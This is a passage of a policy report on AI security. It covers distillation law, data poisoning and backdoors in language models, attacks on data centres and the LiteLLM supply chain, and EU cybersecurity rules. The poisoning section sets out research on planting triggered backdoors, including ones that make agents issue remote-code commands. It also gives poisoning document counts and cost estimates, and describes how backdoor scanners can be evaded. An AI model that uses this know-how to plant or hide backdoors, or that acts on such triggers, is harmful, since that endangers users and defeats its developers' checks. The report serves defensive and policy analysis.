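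American criminal law is also uncertain. The Supreme Court read the main federal hacking statute narrowly in 2021, so breaking a website's terms is probably not enough for a conviction under it. Prosecutors might do better with fraud charges over false identities or payment details. The EU's hacking directive has a similar gap.

The law does not treat all unauthorised distillation as theft. Any deception used to get access is the most clearly unlawful part. A company that openly bought access and trained a competing model on the answers, despite a clause forbidding it, would be in breach of contract, but in most places it would probably have broken no other law.

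### Bills and sanctions

Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in June that US export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. The controls restrict the sale of chips and software, whereas a distiller receives text from a public service.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which members of the House of Representatives introduced on 15 April, would fill part of this gap. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess such attacks and publish a list of the organisations responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, but it still needed votes in the full House and the Senate.

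The US government already had other tools but hesitated to use them. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying a listed firm without a licence. By June 2026 the administration had still not listed the company, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). The law behind the October sanctions on Ding's company could in theory also apply to distillers, but only if the government concluded that they had stolen trade secrets.

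A US licensing rule did take effect on 19 November. It requires foreign data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, with a threshold of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule applies regardless of how a company gets its training data, so it affects developers that never distilled a model as much as those that did. It could still hurt distillers more than a ban on distillation would, because they need computing power to pretrain the student model.

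### The developers' own training data

American developers also built their models on other people's work, often without asking. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing them over it. Many of these people probably find it odd that an AI company would complain about unauthorised training.

Distilling a model is comparable to training one on books. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training Claude on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. The judge considered learning from a text separately from how the company had obtained it. By the same reasoning, a distiller may learn from answers it obtained honestly, but using fake accounts to obtain them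 is a problem.

Developers can reply that a distiller uses their work to build a direct substitute, while a language model does not replace any particular novel. This argument is stronger against novelists than against news websites, whose readers may now ask a chatbot instead of visiting.

Unauthorised distillation can be harmful even if the objection is sound. A distilled model that has lost its safeguards and can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous however the original developer got its training data. But this danger is a reason to restrict dangerous models, including those a company develops without copying anyone. It does little to justify protecting a developer from a cheaper rival whose model writes equally good code.

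## Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data to change how the finished model behaves. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model behaves normally the rest of the time, so its developer may never notice. Anthropic points out that anyone with a website or blog can write something that a model may later be trained on.

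### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI and data science.

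The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each model was normally trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times.

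The researchers used a harmless backdoor that was supposed to make the model write gibberish when the trigger appeared. This is easy to measure in a model that has had no further training. They measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but 100 were not enough.

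Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, an existing model learned to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. In another, the researchers fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a small, specialised dataset) to obey harmful requests that contained the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well the attack worked.

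Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, though more training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They also do not know whether more complicated behaviours need more documents, and Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models. This last gap is serious because the largest model in the experiment took only about 2 × 10^22 operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly one five-hundredth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

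### Why a fixed number is worse than a percentage

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-weight one. If an attacker had to poison 0.1 per cent of the text, they would need about 7,000 documents of the same length for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger, and a developer could protect itself by collecting more clean text. But if 250 documents are enough whatever the model's size, collecting more text doesn't help, and it gives the attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

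Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Another probable factor is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does not teach the model to respond to the trigger differently.

The poisoned share of the training data still matters for some kinds of poisoning. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, fine-tuned models on innocent-looking answers that gave them a liking for a particular target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. In their tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model became worse at predicting ordinary text as the poisoned share grew. Both kinds of poisoning change a model's everyday behaviour, which clean examples can counteract. That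 may be why the share matters more for them than for a rare trigger.

### What the 2026 experiments add

Backdoors that are more useful to an attacker seem to need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a model with 4 billion weights so that it would secretly misuse its software tools. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no attempt succeeded with fewer than 750, even when those made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common at about 1,000.

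In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive all the later steps that turn a model into an agent. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, kept the post-training data clean, and checked whether the agent would issue a command that let an attacker run code on the user's computer. One trigger was a rare string of characters. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's request without any action by the attacker.

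| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The figures are the share of requests for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. In a single attempt, the largest model produced it about half the time when the trigger was the file path and about 2 per cent of the time when it was the rare string. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command.

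In the same study, 250 documents had no effect in any of five runs. These documents were much shorter than those in the gibberish experiment, at about 200 tokens each instead of 1,680, so the two results are not fully comparable. A model with 2,500 of them in its training data, slightly more text in total than the 250 gibberish documents, produced the command for 1.4 per cent of requests. The figure of 250 therefore applies to gibberish, and more dangerous behaviour may take many times as much poisoned text.

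Experiments have given conflicting results on whether larger models are more vulnerable after post-training. Hu and colleagues found that they were. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over a competitor and found the opposite. Their smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect after fine-tuning, while much larger ones kept less than 15 per cent. The results may differ because fine-tuning corrects an everyday preference more easily than a response to a rare trigger. Both studies tested only models far smaller than the leading ones.

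An attacker must also get the text into the training data, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. Graf and colleagues simulated planting comments on web pages, without posting any. Only 3.4 per cent of pages had a comment section, 71.9 per cent of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those pages passed the usual quality filters. The chance of success is therefore about 0.13 per cent per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. A spam operation could manage that, but someone might well notice.

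### Weights, code and borrowed components

An attacker with access to a model's files can change its weights directly. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) demonstrates this. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model so that it named the wrong man as the first on the moon but otherwise worked normally. The company then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that closely resembled the original developer's. It did this as a warning.

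Altered training code can have the same effect even when the data is clean. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed this in 2021 by changing the code that scores a model's errors during training. An insider or intruder who can edit that code therefore doesn't need to plant poisoned data on the web.

Developers can also bring in a problem when they use someone else's model or dataset. Some datasets contain only a list of web addresses, so whoever controls an address can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that, for about $60, an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 per cent (40,000) of the 400 million captioned images listed in LAION-400M.

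### Outside the laboratory

Researchers planted all the backdoors described above. The closest cases from ordinary use are the malicious models on Hugging Face, about a hundred of them, that the security firm JFrog reported in 2024. These could run harmful code on the computer that loaded them, an attack that does not require the model to have learned anything.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that a pro-Russian network had published millions of articles, and that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time when asked about them. The articles may have reached the chatbots through web searches rather than training data. If so, removing them from search results would solve the problem, whereas a developer might have to retrain a poisoned model.

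The lack of known backdoors is only weak evidence that models have none. An attacker who saves a backdoor for a war has no reason to use it before then, and outsiders usually cannot inspect a closed model's training data.

### Filters, records and signatures

Filtering removes suspicious documents before training. Ordinary quality filters already remove some poisoned documents by accident. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, they removed about 94 per cent of the pages with planted comments that reached them. But if a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. If 2,500 poisoned documents reach a developer, a filter that catches 90 per cent leaves 250, and it would have to catch more than 96 per cent to leave fewer than 100.

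Developers can filter training data strictly, because wrongly discarding 1 per cent of the text does little harm. By contrast, a detector of distillers that wrongly blocked 1 per cent of customers would do real damage.

Strict filtering helps less when poisoned documents look normal, and the most effective ones in the agent experiment read like ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning their data, including a filter model given exact details of how the attack worked and another model that rewrote every answer, but none reliably stopped the attack. Their main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, so this warning is more relevant to companies that buy a complete dataset than to those that filter web data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz et al. (2026) taught a model a secret that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for it would have found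 nothing.

Provenance records show where each document came from, when the developer collected it and which models were trained on it. Once someone finds a poisoned document, the developer can use these records to remove others from the same source and work out which models are affected, though the records do not prevent poisoning. They are most useful for data from contractors and licensed archives. For a web page by an unknown author, the record may contain little more than its web address.

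A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since someone signed it. It works well against tampered weights and swapped files. Anyone who checked for the original developer's signature would have rejected Mithril's edited model, and a fingerprint for each image in a dataset would reveal replacements. Harmless changes, such as resizing an image, also alter the fingerprint, so users would lose some good data. Signatures do not detect poisoned data that was in the file before it was signed.

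### Testing a finished model

Ordinary tests do little to detect backdoors. In the agent experiment, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model.

Specialised scanners do better. Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The sample of clean models is small, though. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about 5 per cent of the time.

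The scanner has the suspect model generate text freely and searches the output for a memorised trigger. This works poorly when the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a trial of this step on a model whose trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

Another approach is to examine the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But an attacker who knew the method could train a model to evade it. In a first trial with three backdoored models and five clean ones, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* marked clean models as suspicious.

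There may be no complete solution. In 2022 Goldwasser and other cryptographers proved, under standard assumptions, that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal. A scan that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe, though scans are still valuable when they do find a backdoor.

For agents, Hu and colleagues think it more practical to check commands before they run and to limit what the agent may do. These measures can work even when nobody knows the trigger. They depend on people taking the checks seriously, and Anthropic found that people approving Claude Code's commands easily miss disguised ones. They also don't help when a poisoned model does its damage through bad advice.

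### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. They must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Their providers must take, "where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
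- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model fail
- attacks on confidentiality, and attacks that exploit flaws in the model

A provider must be able to detect poisoning and deal with it, as well as prevent it. The main duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", a term that doesn't easily cover an employee with permission to edit the training code. But the list of attacks is not limited to those parties, so a regulator could still argue that a provider must guard against poisoning by its own staff.

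The EU has postponed these duties, which were to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys.

One reason for the delay was that the supporting standards were late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, but the cybersecurity standard for Article 15, prEN 18282, was still a draft at the end of that year. Without a finished standard, each provider has to decide for itself which measures against poisoning are "appropriate", and the experiments suggest that even specialists would disagree.

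Some high-risk systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Most of that law applies from 11 December 2027. If a product meets its essential cybersecurity requirements, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. This saves companies from proving the same thing twice, but they may treat the AI system like any other software and overlook its training. To help prevent this, the AI Act's preamble calls for the risk assessment to consider data poisoning.

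Providers of high-risk systems often build on a general-purpose model from another company. A firm that sells a recruitment tool can test how the tool behaves, but it can't search the model's training data for 250 poisoned documents. The AI Act requires the model's developer to tell the firm the type and provenance of those data. This helps the firm choose a supplier but is unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

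### Whether checking the data is enough

The developer of the underlying model is in a better position to prevent poisoning, yet the rules for developers are less specific. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes one security measure against sabotage, which is to check training data for tampering. Otherwise, it mentions reviewing training data for poisoning only as one example of how a developer might gather information about risks.

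| Method of attack | Article 15 (high-risk systems) | Code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Named | Check for tampering |
| Poisoned component from elsewhere | Named | No specific measure |
| Altered training code | General duty only | General access controls |
| Tampered finished weights | General duty only | Access controls and encryption |

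Checking the data is the right place to start against text planted on the web, but the code does not specify how thorough the check must be. A developer could say it had checked after searching for strange strings of characters, but that search would probably miss poisoned text written as ordinary prose. Because the code generally expects state-of-the-art measures, the AI Office could ask for more thorough checks as methods improve.

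Even a thorough check of the data would not stop someone with valid access from changing the training code or the finished weights instead.

Article 15 will not fill this gap for many of the most important products. A programming agent that runs commands on its users' computers is close to what Hu and colleagues tested, but software development is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the agent's model is capable enough to be in the systemic-risk class, the code applies to a developer that has signed it. Below that class, neither the code's security rules nor Article 15 will normally apply.

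The code could close part of the gap cheaply by asking developers to sign the approved versions of their datasets, training code and weights, and to verify the signatures before each training run and each release. Backdoor scanners are still too unreliable for the code to require a clean result. But developers could run the best ones available and include the results in their reports to the AI Office, which would then at least know which models had not been tested.

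## Attacks on data centres and suppliers

A developer that checks its data and signs its weights still depends on contractors, and on buildings and software that belong to others. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and criminals put malicious code into LiteLLM, a software package that many AI companies use. Neither attack targeted a particular model, so general security laws matter more here than the AI Act.

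### The drone strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. Within days, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a site in Bahrain when it landed nearby, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

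AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are far enough apart that a single fault should not stop them all. The UAE region has three, and the drones disabled two. Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain* notes that AWS designed its regions to survive the loss of one zone, not a coordinated attack on several. If each zone had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, two particular zones would both fail in one month out of 10,000. This calculation suits accidents such as burst pipes but not attacks, because an enemy can choose to hit both zones.

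Servers, storage and databases failed across the two regions. The ride-hailing company Careem, two payments firms and several large banks reported disruptions. None of the affected firms that Tom's Hardware names develops leading AI models.

In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Markovic (2026) in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. The database company MongoDB marked the incident as resolved to tidy its status page, but wrote in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that customers could not move, back up or restore their Bahrain workloads.

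Most customers restored their systems in other regions from backups or data they had copied in time, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*. AWS had advised them in the first days to back up immediately and consider moving, according to Goel (2026), *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Customers in Bahrain then had roughly a month before the region went offline.

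An AI developer should not count on having that month, and copying the data out under a strict limit on outgoing data could take most of it. The developer therefore needs to have a copy of its weights and training data in another region already. Each extra copy gives a thief another target, but an encrypted backup is fairly safe because nobody has to decrypt it until the original is lost.

Chips are harder to replace. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is. A developer with a perfect backup may still have nowhere to run it. The developer could reserve chips in a second region, but few companies will pay for large numbers of idle chips, so most would have to decide in advance which services to shut down.

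### The LiteLLM compromises

LiteLLM is an open-source package that passes an application's requests to different AI models. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), the March attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. A criminal group called TeamPCP published a corrupted version of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system installed it automatically, which let the group steal the credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM.

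On 24 March TeamPCP used them to publish two malicious versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that these were online for about 40 minutes and searched each computer they were installed on for passwords, cloud credentials and other access keys. The project released a clean version six days later, but its users also had to replace every key the malware could have read.

In August the security firm Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen material and linked its files to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Nvidia and Microsoft. CloudSEK, another security firm, counted a similar number of organisations but stressed that they were exposed, not confirmed to have been broken into. Any keys that had not been replaced since March could still be used in August.

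The best-known victim was Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code, but Mercor has not confirmed this. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI investigated whether its own training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the attackers may also have obtained training methods.

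If they did, they got algorithmic insights without accessing a developer's own network. Developers could have reduced the damage by telling Mercor less, for example by splitting a project among several contractors or hiding what the data was for. But an expert who doesn't know what a task is for will probably produce worse data.

*Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta as a client because of the breach, but was in talks in July to double its valuation to $20 billion. The breach apparently did not deter investors.

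In October attackers compromised LiteLLM again, as Wang (2026), an engineer at the company, describes in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. In May somebody had accidentally published a master key for an internal tool. The company noticed and removed the key but never revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used it to get control of LiteLLM's code, and on 21 October published another malicious version.

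LiteLLM normally required each release to be approved from an account tied to a physical device in its office. To publish fixes faster, the company had relaxed this rule that week and let any two engineers release a version. The attacker had stolen two engineers' credentials and used one set to request the release and the other to approve it, so the two-person requirement did not stop a single intruder. Wang adds that the attacker also held an owner's credentials and could have switched the old rule off anyway.

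The October version stayed on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, for about two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security firm Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads. Within hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when the article was published.

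In March the malware did not reach users who had fixed the exact version they installed (pinning) or who used LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image. In October the attacker corrupted the official images too, so pinning was the safer of the two practices. Waiting a few days before installing any new version would have avoided both attacks, but it also delays security fixes, so a company needs a way to let urgent ones through. The most effective precaution is probably to keep powerful credentials off the machines that build and test software, where malware could steal them.

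### NIS2 and the model developer

The EU's main cybersecurity law for companies is NIS2, a 2022 directive that member states turn into national law. It applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, which include cloud services and data centres. These organisations must manage risks to their systems and to the "physical environment" of those systems. Their duties include backups, recovery plans and checks on suppliers. For the most important organisations, national law must set a maximum fine of at least EUR 10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

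An operator in Europe would therefore have to consider the kind of damage AWS suffered in the Gulf. NIS2 requires it to plan for the loss of a building, but not to shoot down drones. Since March, a plan that assumes attackers will hit only one zone at a time has looked less adequate.

Model developers are not named on the list, but a developer could still fall under NIS2 as a cloud provider or a research organisation. It might count as a cloud provider because the directive's preamble includes software sold as an online service among cloud services. But the definition requires remote access to "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", and a chatbot gives its customers answers rather than access to computing resources. The argument is stronger for a developer that also lets customers train or host their own versions of a model. Research organisations are those whose main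 goal is applied research for commercial use. That category might fit a laboratory that sells little, but it is a poor fit for a company with millions of customers.

If a developer falls under NIS2, its duties cover all the systems it uses for its operations, presumably including the machines on which it trains unreleased models. This would partly fill the gap that the AI Act may leave before release. But running a data centre only for its own use does not make a company a data-centre operator under NIS2. A developer that moves its weights from a rented building to its own could therefore improve its security but no longer be covered by the directive.

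### Buildings and software products

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, also from 2022, covers physical threats such as sabotage, terrorism and natural disasters, which makes it relevant to drone strikes. It required member states to identify their critical organisations, including those in digital infrastructure, by 17 July 2026. However, Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure from the main duties, including risk assessments, resilience measures and incident reports, because NIS2 is supposed to cover them. Member states may impose stricter rules of their own.

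The directive still protects data centres indirectly, since its full duties apply to the critical electricity companies that supply them. This matters because a saboteur who cannot get into the data centre may find a substation easier to reach.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and most software that people download. Manufacturers have had to report serious security incidents since 11 September 2026, well before most of the Act's other duties begin. Reportable incidents include the introduction of malicious code into a product or a user's systems, a description that closely fits both LiteLLM attacks. The March attack happened before the reporting duty began, and the October attack happened about six weeks after.

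It is less clear whether the Act covers LiteLLM. Free open-source software is exempt if its makers do not earn money from it, but LiteLLM also has an enterprise version, so its maker would struggle to claim the exemption for everything it publishes. The company discovered the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC on 21 October, so if the duty applied, it had until about 13:00 UTC on 22 October to send an early warning.

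From December 2027, manufacturers must also take care when they build third-party components into their products. For an AI company that sells a desktop app, these components include small open-source packages that its engineers may have added without much thought. Online services with no accompanying product generally fall under NIS2 rather than the Act.

### A theft from a rented data centre

Suppose an American developer has signed the EU code of practice and sells one of the most capable models in Europe. It keeps a copy of the weights in a rented data centre in Germany. At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, the data centre's operator discovers that an intruder has copied the weights. The operator tells the developer at 09:00 on Wednesday.

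| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The operator | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Early warning by Tuesday 09:00, fuller notification by Thursday 09:00, final report within a month of that notification |
| NIS2 | The developer, if it counts as a cloud provider or research organisation and the incident is significant for it | The same kind of authority | Early warning by Thursday 09:00, fuller notification by Saturday 09:00, final report within a month of that notification |
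| Cyber Resilience Act | The developer, if the theft seriously affects the security of a product it sells | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning by Thursday 09:00, fuller notification by Saturday 09:00, final report within a month of that notification |
| General Data Protection Regulation | The developer, if the theft exposes personal data and creates a risk for people | Data protection authority | Saturday 09:00 |
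| Code of practice for AI models | The developer | AI Office | Monday 8 March |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Nobody, unless national law goes further | None | None |

The data-centre operator has the clearest duty to report stolen model weights. Under the Commission's 2024 rules for cloud and data-centre companies, an incident is significant if a suspected attacker has compromised the confidentiality of data connected with the service. The rules also cover stolen trade secrets, but only the reporting company's own, so that criterion does not cover weights that belong to a developer.

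The developer may have duties under data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act. European data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so copying its weights could count as a personal data breach. The Act also covers remote processing that a product needs to work, which might include the servers behind a chatbot's phone app. It is debatable whether stolen weights make the app less secure, since it still works as before.

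A cautious developer might therefore send four reports about one theft within five days, each on a different form. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for several of these reports. This would save work during an emergency, when the same few engineers are both investigating the incident and explaining it to officials.

The gaps in these rules are more serious than the overlaps. In the example, the operator waited two days before it told the developer, and NIS2 may allow that. The directive requires operators to tell customers, where appropriate, about incidents likely to disrupt their service, but copying files does not disrupt it. Data protection law requires an operator that handles personal data for a customer to report a breach to that customer without undue delay, but the operator could argue that weights are not personal data. A developer should therefore require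 the operator, by contract, to report incidents within a few hours. Until the developer knows about the theft, it cannot change its keys or look for the intruder elsewhere on its network.

The AI Office is the last to learn of the theft, although it is the only recipient whose main job is to understand what the stolen model can do. NIS2 does not require the national authority to forward the operator's report to the AI Office. That authority may not be in the country where the theft happened, because cloud and data-centre companies generally fall under the jurisdiction of the country where they have their main EU establishment. If that country is Ireland, an Irish authority will be the first to learn of a theft near Frankfurt.

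If the developer had not signed the code, it would have no fixed deadline for reporting to the AI Office, and under the Act's definition it might not have to report at all. The simplest remedy would be to require national authorities to pass any report of stolen weights to the AI Office within a day. Officials who know what the model can do could then decide whether to warn others, such as hospitals if the model is good at hacking.

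### Suppliers and gigafactories

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which currently deals mainly with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and security certification. The new version would let the EU identify suppliers as high-risk because of the countries that control them, and ban their equipment from key parts of critical networks. The rules would apply across the sectors in NIS2, so they could cover cloud and data-centre companies. The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

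Such a ban could keep a hostile state's equipment out of the systems that connect and cool a data centre. This would help against hardware backdoors, which customers can hardly detect. It would not have prevented the LiteLLM incident, because LiteLLM's maker is American and became dangerous only when it lost control of its credentials. The proposal covers suppliers that may harm their customers deliberately, but the suppliers in the 2026 incidents had poor security or bad luck.

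The EU also plans to help pay for AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Under its rules, EuroHPC, the European body that funds supercomputers and now these sites, can limit participation by foreign suppliers for security reasons. This power covers who takes part but doesn't govern how well the finished site resists an intruder. A gigafactory that rents out computing power would presumably fall under NIS2 as well.

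The EU can more easily require stricter security from data centres as a condition of public funding, because nobody has to accept a grant. Before construction starts, it could require hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing and a tested plan for coping with the loss of the site.

### The July 2026 action plan

On 7 July 2026 the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, most of which protects other organisations from AI models. The EU will build its own capacity to evaluate models by 2027 (European Commission, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). ENISA will draft a blueprint for giving European organisations access to the most advanced models, and will help create a platform where hospitals, banks and energy companies can test AI for their own defence.

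The announcement contains no new measure to protect weights, training methods or AI data centres, and refers instead to existing law, including the AI Act, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations and notes that Europe must negotiate for access to American models such as Mythos.

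The Commission's priorities are understandable, since Europe has many hospitals and power companies to protect and few leading AI models. One part of the plan, a campaign to secure critical open-source software, could also help AI developers. If it covered packages like LiteLLM, it might prevent more thefts from AI companies than another rule about their own networks would.

But wider access gives attackers more targets. Evaluation centres, testing platforms and approved users all need credentials for powerful models. In the Mythos incident, unauthorised users got in through a contractor. The blueprint should therefore set security conditions for the organisations that receive access as well as for the companies that grant it.

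### Sabotage as policy

The laws discussed so far try to prevent sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that governments may come to rely on it.

One argument for why states might attack data centres starts with a state getting close to superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Its rivals would fear that the state might use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everybody. Either outcome could threaten a rival's survival, so rivals would have a strong reason to stop the project early. They could begin with spying and covert hacking of training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres.

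Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think threats to attack data centres are believable because the sites are large and vulnerable. They think each state would expect others to sabotage any rush to build superintelligence, so none would try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already roughly describes the position of the great powers. To make this deterrence more stable, they want states to be clear about what would provoke an attack and to build data centres away from cities.

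One objection, made by Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that states cannot reliably tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Satellite images show a large data centre but not a better training method. A nervous government could bomb a site that serves ordinary chatbots, or miss the site where superintelligence is being developed.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than the name suggests. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, makes this criticism. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, which gives both sides a reason to wait. Here the threat is to attack first, so a state that thinks its rival is near success has a reason to hurry. But bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war both sides want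 to avoid, so a leader may well hesitate, and a rival who expects this will not be deterred.

Sabotage might also only delay a developer. One with a recent backup loses chips and time but keeps the model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that delay is enough if the attacker can strike again, though a project that expects repeated attacks will hide its facilities or spread them out.

The Gulf strikes are some evidence that states will attack commercial data centres and that the damage can last for many months. Iran gave Amazon's support for the US military as its reason, not any race to superintelligence, so the strikes are not an example of the theory.

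Iran has since made the threat more general, openly trying to deter others from building AI infrastructure. In late March the Revolutionary Guard listed 18 companies as possible targets, including the Emirati AI firm G42. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that aid attacks on Iran, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

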